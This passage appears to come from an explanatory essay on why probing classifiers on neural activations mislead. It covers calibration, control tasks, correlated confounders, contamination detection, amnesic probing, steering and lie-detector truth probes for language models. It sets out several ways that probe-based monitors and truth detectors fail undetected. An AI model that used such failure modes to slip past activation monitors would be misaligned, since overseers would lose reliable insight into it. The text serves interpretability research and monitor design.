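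Miscalibration loosens this bound. In the earlier table of 1,000 questions, where the model answers 66% correctly, $H(T)$ is 0.925 bits. The overconfident probe has a log loss of 0.953 bits, so the estimate of the information is −0.028 bits, which is useless as a lower bound. Correcting the probabilities to the true shares lowers the log loss to 0.900 bits and raises the estimate to 0.025 bits. Anyone who estimates information with a probe should therefore recalibrate the probe first.

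Pimentel and colleagues had the same problem in their own experiments. They compared activations from BERT, which depend on the whole sentence, with fastText vectors, which are the same for a word wherever it occurs. In theory, BERT's activations must contain at least as much information about a word's tag as fastText vectors do, yet the estimate for BERT was lower in six of eleven languages (by 0.13 bits in Turkish). Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to imperfect probes.

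Their theory also has an awkward consequence. If every sentence produces different activations, the activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself, whatever the network has learned. They conclude that researchers should instead study how easy the information is to extract, and admit that nobody had a good measure of that. Selectivity is a rough attempt at one. For a monitor, it makes sense to use the best probe available, memorisation included, provided that the test cases are new in the relevant way. But a claim about what the network has worked out needs some limit on what the probe could have worked out for itself. (The two camps may be closer than they sound. According to Belinkov, later work found control tasks and the information-based alternative almost equivalent, in theory and in practice.)

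A different problem appeared when Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, replaced the probe with a trained prompt. Their method puts the question to GPT-2 as text, and learns a short series of vectors that go in front of it and steer the model towards the answer. They tested it on the real tags and on random ones, and also on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights:

| Method | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Random tags, trained GPT-2 | Real tags, random weights | Random tags, random weights |
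|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| Probe with hidden layers | 94.0% | 69.6% | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Linear probe | 89.6% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 35.8% |

On a network with random weights, prompting hardly beats always guessing the most common tag (12.6%), while both probes learn a good deal. This suggests that prompting learns the least by itself. Its selectivity would imply that it learns the most, since it is the lowest of the three methods (19.8, against 24.4 and 40.8).

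Control tasks assume that accuracy on random labels depends only on the probe, but all three methods did much worse on those labels when the network's weights were also random. The trained network must therefore help with them, probably by making words easy to identify. Random weights aren't a perfect baseline for prompting either, because a prompt works through the network's own layers, and an untrained network may have nothing for it to steer. Li and colleagues leave the explanation open. It seems safest to run both controls and be wary of any ranking that depends on only one.

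### A correlated property in place of the right one

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, trained probes for a concept that the activations did not contain. In one experiment, the network's main task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another. The concept was whether the second sentence includes a negation word such as "never", which is more common in contradictions. Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned the network only on examples without negation words, so that representing negation would not help with the main task, then trained a probe for negation on its activations.

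The experiment varied how often the main-task label and the concept label agreed in the probe's data. When they agreed in 50% of cases, and so were uncorrelated, the probe was right about half the time, as it should be if the concept is absent from the activations. The probe's accuracy rose with the agreement because it was reading activations for the main task, which increasingly predicted the concept label too.

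Such a probe can pass a calibration test perfectly. Suppose the labels agree in 80% of 1,000 cases, and the activations reveal the main-task label but nothing else about the concept:

| Main-task label | Concept present | Concept absent | Probability from the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 400 | 100 | 0.80 |
| No contradiction | 100 | 400 | 0.20 |

Of the cases to which the probe assigns a probability of 0.80, 80% are positive, as are 20% of those assigned 0.20, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. The AUROC is 0.80. Refitting the probe on new data of the same kind gives the same direction, because the main task is easy to find. On data where all four combinations are equally common, half of the cases assigned 0.80 are positive, the ECE is 0.30 and the AUROC is 0.50.

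Someone who suspects that the probe is reading the main task can also find the fault in the original data, by testing how well the probe ranks cases within each row of the table, where the suspected property is fixed. The probe gives every case in a row the same probability, so its AUROC within a row is 0.50. A calibration check would miss the fault because the probe is perfectly calibrated within each row.

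Kumar, Tan and Sharma propose a similar measure, the spuriousness score. It uses only the cases where the two labels disagree, and compares the probe's accuracy on them, $A$, with the accuracy $A^\ast$ of a probe trained while the main-task label stays fixed:

$$\psi = \left|\,1 - \frac{A}{A^\ast}\right| .$$

In the example, the probe is wrong on all 200 of these cases and the comparison probe has chance accuracy (0.5), so $\psi = |1 - 0/0.5| = 1$. Both checks require somebody to think of the right confounder and label it.

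#### When the concept is there too

Kumar, Tan and Sharma prove that a probe can fail to use the right property even if the concept's own activations separate the classes perfectly. For example, a network could have two units, one for the concept and one for the main task. When the concept and task labels agree, the activations are $(1, 1)$ for positives and $(-1, -1)$ for negatives. When they disagree, the activations are $(3, -1)$ and $(-3, 1)$.

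A probe that reads only the concept unit classifies every case correctly, and the nearest case is a distance of 1 from its boundary. A probe that weights both units equally also classifies every case correctly, but the nearest case is $\sqrt 2 \approx 1.41$ away. Unpenalised logistic regression on separable data converges to the direction with the widest gap between the classes, so it learns equal weights, 45 degrees from the concept direction. It gives a new positive at $(1, -1)$ a score of zero and a probability of 0.5.

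Refitting on new samples of such data won't reveal the tilt, because each sample gives the same weights. Balancing the four combinations doesn't remove it, because this probe's direction depends on which cases lie nearest to the boundary, not on how many there are. Balancing does correct the class-mean difference, which then points exactly along the concept unit.

### Texts from different years

Detecting benchmark contamination is a current example of how hard these controls are in practice. A benchmark is contaminated if its questions were in a language model's training data, and a probe might detect this if familiar text leaves a trace in the activations. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) reviews an earlier probe of this kind by Liu and colleagues. It reached an AUROC of 0.698 on WikiMIA, a dataset whose familiar texts date from before the model's training cutoff and whose unfamiliar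 texts date from after it. On another model, whose developers had deliberately added benchmark questions to the training data, the AUROC was only 0.540 for questions added once and 0.519 for questions added twice.

Braun trained a classifier on surface features such as character sequences, text length, averaged word vectors and how predictable the text was to a different model. It used none of the audited model's activations, yet it distinguished the two halves of WikiMIA with a balanced accuracy of about 0.856. On better-matched sets, drawn from the training and validation parts of one collection, it performed at chance (0.49 to 0.52). A contamination probe for WikiMIA could therefore be accurate, calibrated and stable by detecting topics and dates. It may also detect real familiarity with the text, but results on WikiMIA alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

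Subtracting the surface classifier's accuracy from the probe's and attributing the difference to memory can produce false positives. Braun tested this method on simulated data without any contamination, and the false-positive rate was 3% with 96 surface features and 99% with 1,200. A classifier does worse when it has many more features than it can learn from, so the probe appears to beat it.

His final method instead measures how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer, and subtracts the changes found between two sets of unfamiliar text. He applied it to a model whose developers had added a random selection of questions from one benchmark, 7 or 50 times each. One of four tests was significant ($p = 0.0075$). Unexpectedly, this was a test on the questions added 7 times. He then recomputed the correction with eight random splits, and it varied 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as the null distribution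 in the significance test. Including this variation raised the p-value to 0.0745.

A stability test exposed the error only because Braun refitted the control as well as the probe. The study is a small, single-author preprint, and its negative result covers one benchmark and one deliberately contaminated model, so it is better evidence about how to run controls than about whether models have a sense of familiarity.

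### Present but unused

A probe can detect the right property and still mislead people who take it to show how the network reaches its output. Suppose a network uses one unit to classify reviews as positive or negative, while a second unit records whether the text is in the past tense but has no effect on anything later in the network. A probe that reads tense from the second unit may be accurate, calibrated and stable, but it doesn't show how the network classifies reviews.

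Belinkov describes an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021), who trained networks on data in which some linguistic property had the same value in every example and so could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the activations. Kumar, Tan and Sharma used much the same design and found that probes performed at chance. Researchers who train a network this way therefore still have to check whether the property is absent from its activations.

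Testing for use requires changing the activations. Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, remove a property and watch what happens to the network's performance. The removal step trains a linear probe with a weight vector $w$ of length 1, then deletes that direction from every activation:

$$h' = h - (w\cdot h)\,w .$$

They repeat this with new probes until no linear probe can find the property. If the network then does worse at its main task, they infer that it was using the property. They found that how well a probe decodes a property is a poor guide to how much removing that property hurts the network's performance on its main task.

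The inference depends on the probe's direction being right. In the earlier network, one unit carries the concept and the other carries the main task. If the output depends only on the main-task unit, the network doesn't use the concept. But the concept probe weights both units equally, so removing its direction turns $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ into $(0, 0)$, and the network can only guess on those cases. If they make up 80% of the data, main-task accuracy falls from 100% to 60%, and amnesic probing would wrongly conclude that the original network used the concept. The output does depend on the concept after the removal, because the main-task unit then holds half the difference between the two original values.

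Kumar, Tan and Sharma saw both effects in real experiments. They started with classifiers that could not have been using the concept and removed it step by step. On the contradiction task, accuracy eventually fell to chance at every level of correlation they tried above zero. On a synthetic task, they looked at the point where accuracy first dropped, which is where a careful researcher would stop. With agreement in 80% of cases, changing only the concept in the text now moved the classifier's probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal. (Elazar and colleagues also compare their results with the removal of equally many random directions. That controls for general damage, but a random direction rarely hits the main task the way a tilted probe does.)

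Steering adds a direction to the activations instead of deleting it. Marks and Tegmark shifted activations along their truth direction and got language models to treat false statements as true and true ones as false. Steering gives stronger evidence than decoding, since a direction that has no effect on later layers can't change the output. But it has the same weakness as removal. In the two-unit network, adding the probe's direction raises the main-task unit and changes the output, even though the network doesn't use the concept.

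In both kinds of experiment, it is sensible to fit the direction on data where the suspected confounder is constant. In the two-unit network, a probe trained only on cases with the same main-task label would point along the concept unit, and removing or adding that direction would not change the output. A null result does not prove that the property is unused, because the network may use it in a nonlinear form that linear removal leaves intact.

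### Truth, belief and common opinion

Sometimes the labels fit several properties equally well, and nobody can say which one the probe has learned. Levinstein and Herrmann made this argument about truth probes in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024). They tested a probe trained on labelled true and false statements, and a method that uses no labels and looks for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite answers. Both failed to generalise in basic ways, for example to negated statements.

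They argue that we should expect such failures even if language models have beliefs. A lie detector has to detect what the model believes, but the labels record what *is* true. Training cannot distinguish either of these from any other property that matches it on the training statements, such as what most people think. The method without labels has the same problem, because negating a statement also flips common opinion about it.

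Suppose common opinion is right about 950 of 1,000 statements, in equal measure for true and false ones. A probe that detects common opinion can state 0.95 and 0.05, and it will be calibrated on statements of this kind and come back the same on every refit. Only the 50 misconceptions show what it is doing, since it gets all of them wrong. Testing for belief is harder still. It takes statements about which the model itself is mistaken, and there is no independent record of what a model believes. (Levinstein and Herrmann don't conclude that models have no beliefs. They reject several arguments to that effect and treat the question as an empirical one.)

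One reply explains the trouble with negation as a matter of geometry. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, describe the activations of simple statements as

$$h \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau\, p\, t_P ,$$

where $\tau$ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $p$ is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector $t_G$ is a general truth direction, and $t_P$ is one that reverses under negation. On affirmative statements alone, the class-mean difference is proportional to $t_G + t_P$. When this probe scores negated statements, the gap between true and false ones is proportional to

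$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = \lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2 .$$

If $t_P$ is the longer vector, the probe ranks negated statements backwards, even if it did well on affirmative ones. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels $t_P$ and leaves $t_G$. The failure on negated statements is therefore fairly easy to fix, and it does not prove that models lack a general truth direction.

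The conceptual argument still holds after this repair, because common opinion could have a direction of its own with the same geometry. Steering doesn't settle the matter either, since shifting a model's activations towards "most people think so" might well change its answers. Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed four conditions for calling something in a model a belief: accuracy, coherence (under negation, for instance), uniformity across subjects, and use by the model. A probe that met all four would leave far fewer alternative explanations than one that is only accurate. Calibration and stability on a single source of statements are relevant to accuracy but provide little evidence about the other three conditions.

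### Which test exposes which failure

The table's middle columns refer to tests on data from the same source as the probe's training data. The rows on neurons and on the wording of instructions cover failures described in the sections on sparse probes and monitoring.

| What goes wrong | Held-out calibration | Refitting on a new sample | A test that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probe memorises single training cases | Exposes it | Usually exposes it | Any test on new cases |
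| It memorises words, names or topics that recur | Misses it | Misses it | Keeping whole words or topics out of training; a control task |
| It relies on a correlated property | Misses it | Misses it | AUROC with that property held fixed; data that break the correlation |
| It relies on surface differences between two sets of text | Misses it | Misses it | A classifier that sees only the text; random assignment to the sets |
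| It depends on the wording of its training instructions | Misses it | Misses it | Refitting with other wordings |
| A sparse probe picks one of several correlated neurons | Misses it | Exposes it | Comparing the lists from many refits |
| The network doesn't use the property | Misses it | Misses it | Removal or steering, with a direction fitted while confounders stay fixed |
| The probe tracks common opinion instead of truth | Misses it | Misses it | Common misconceptions |
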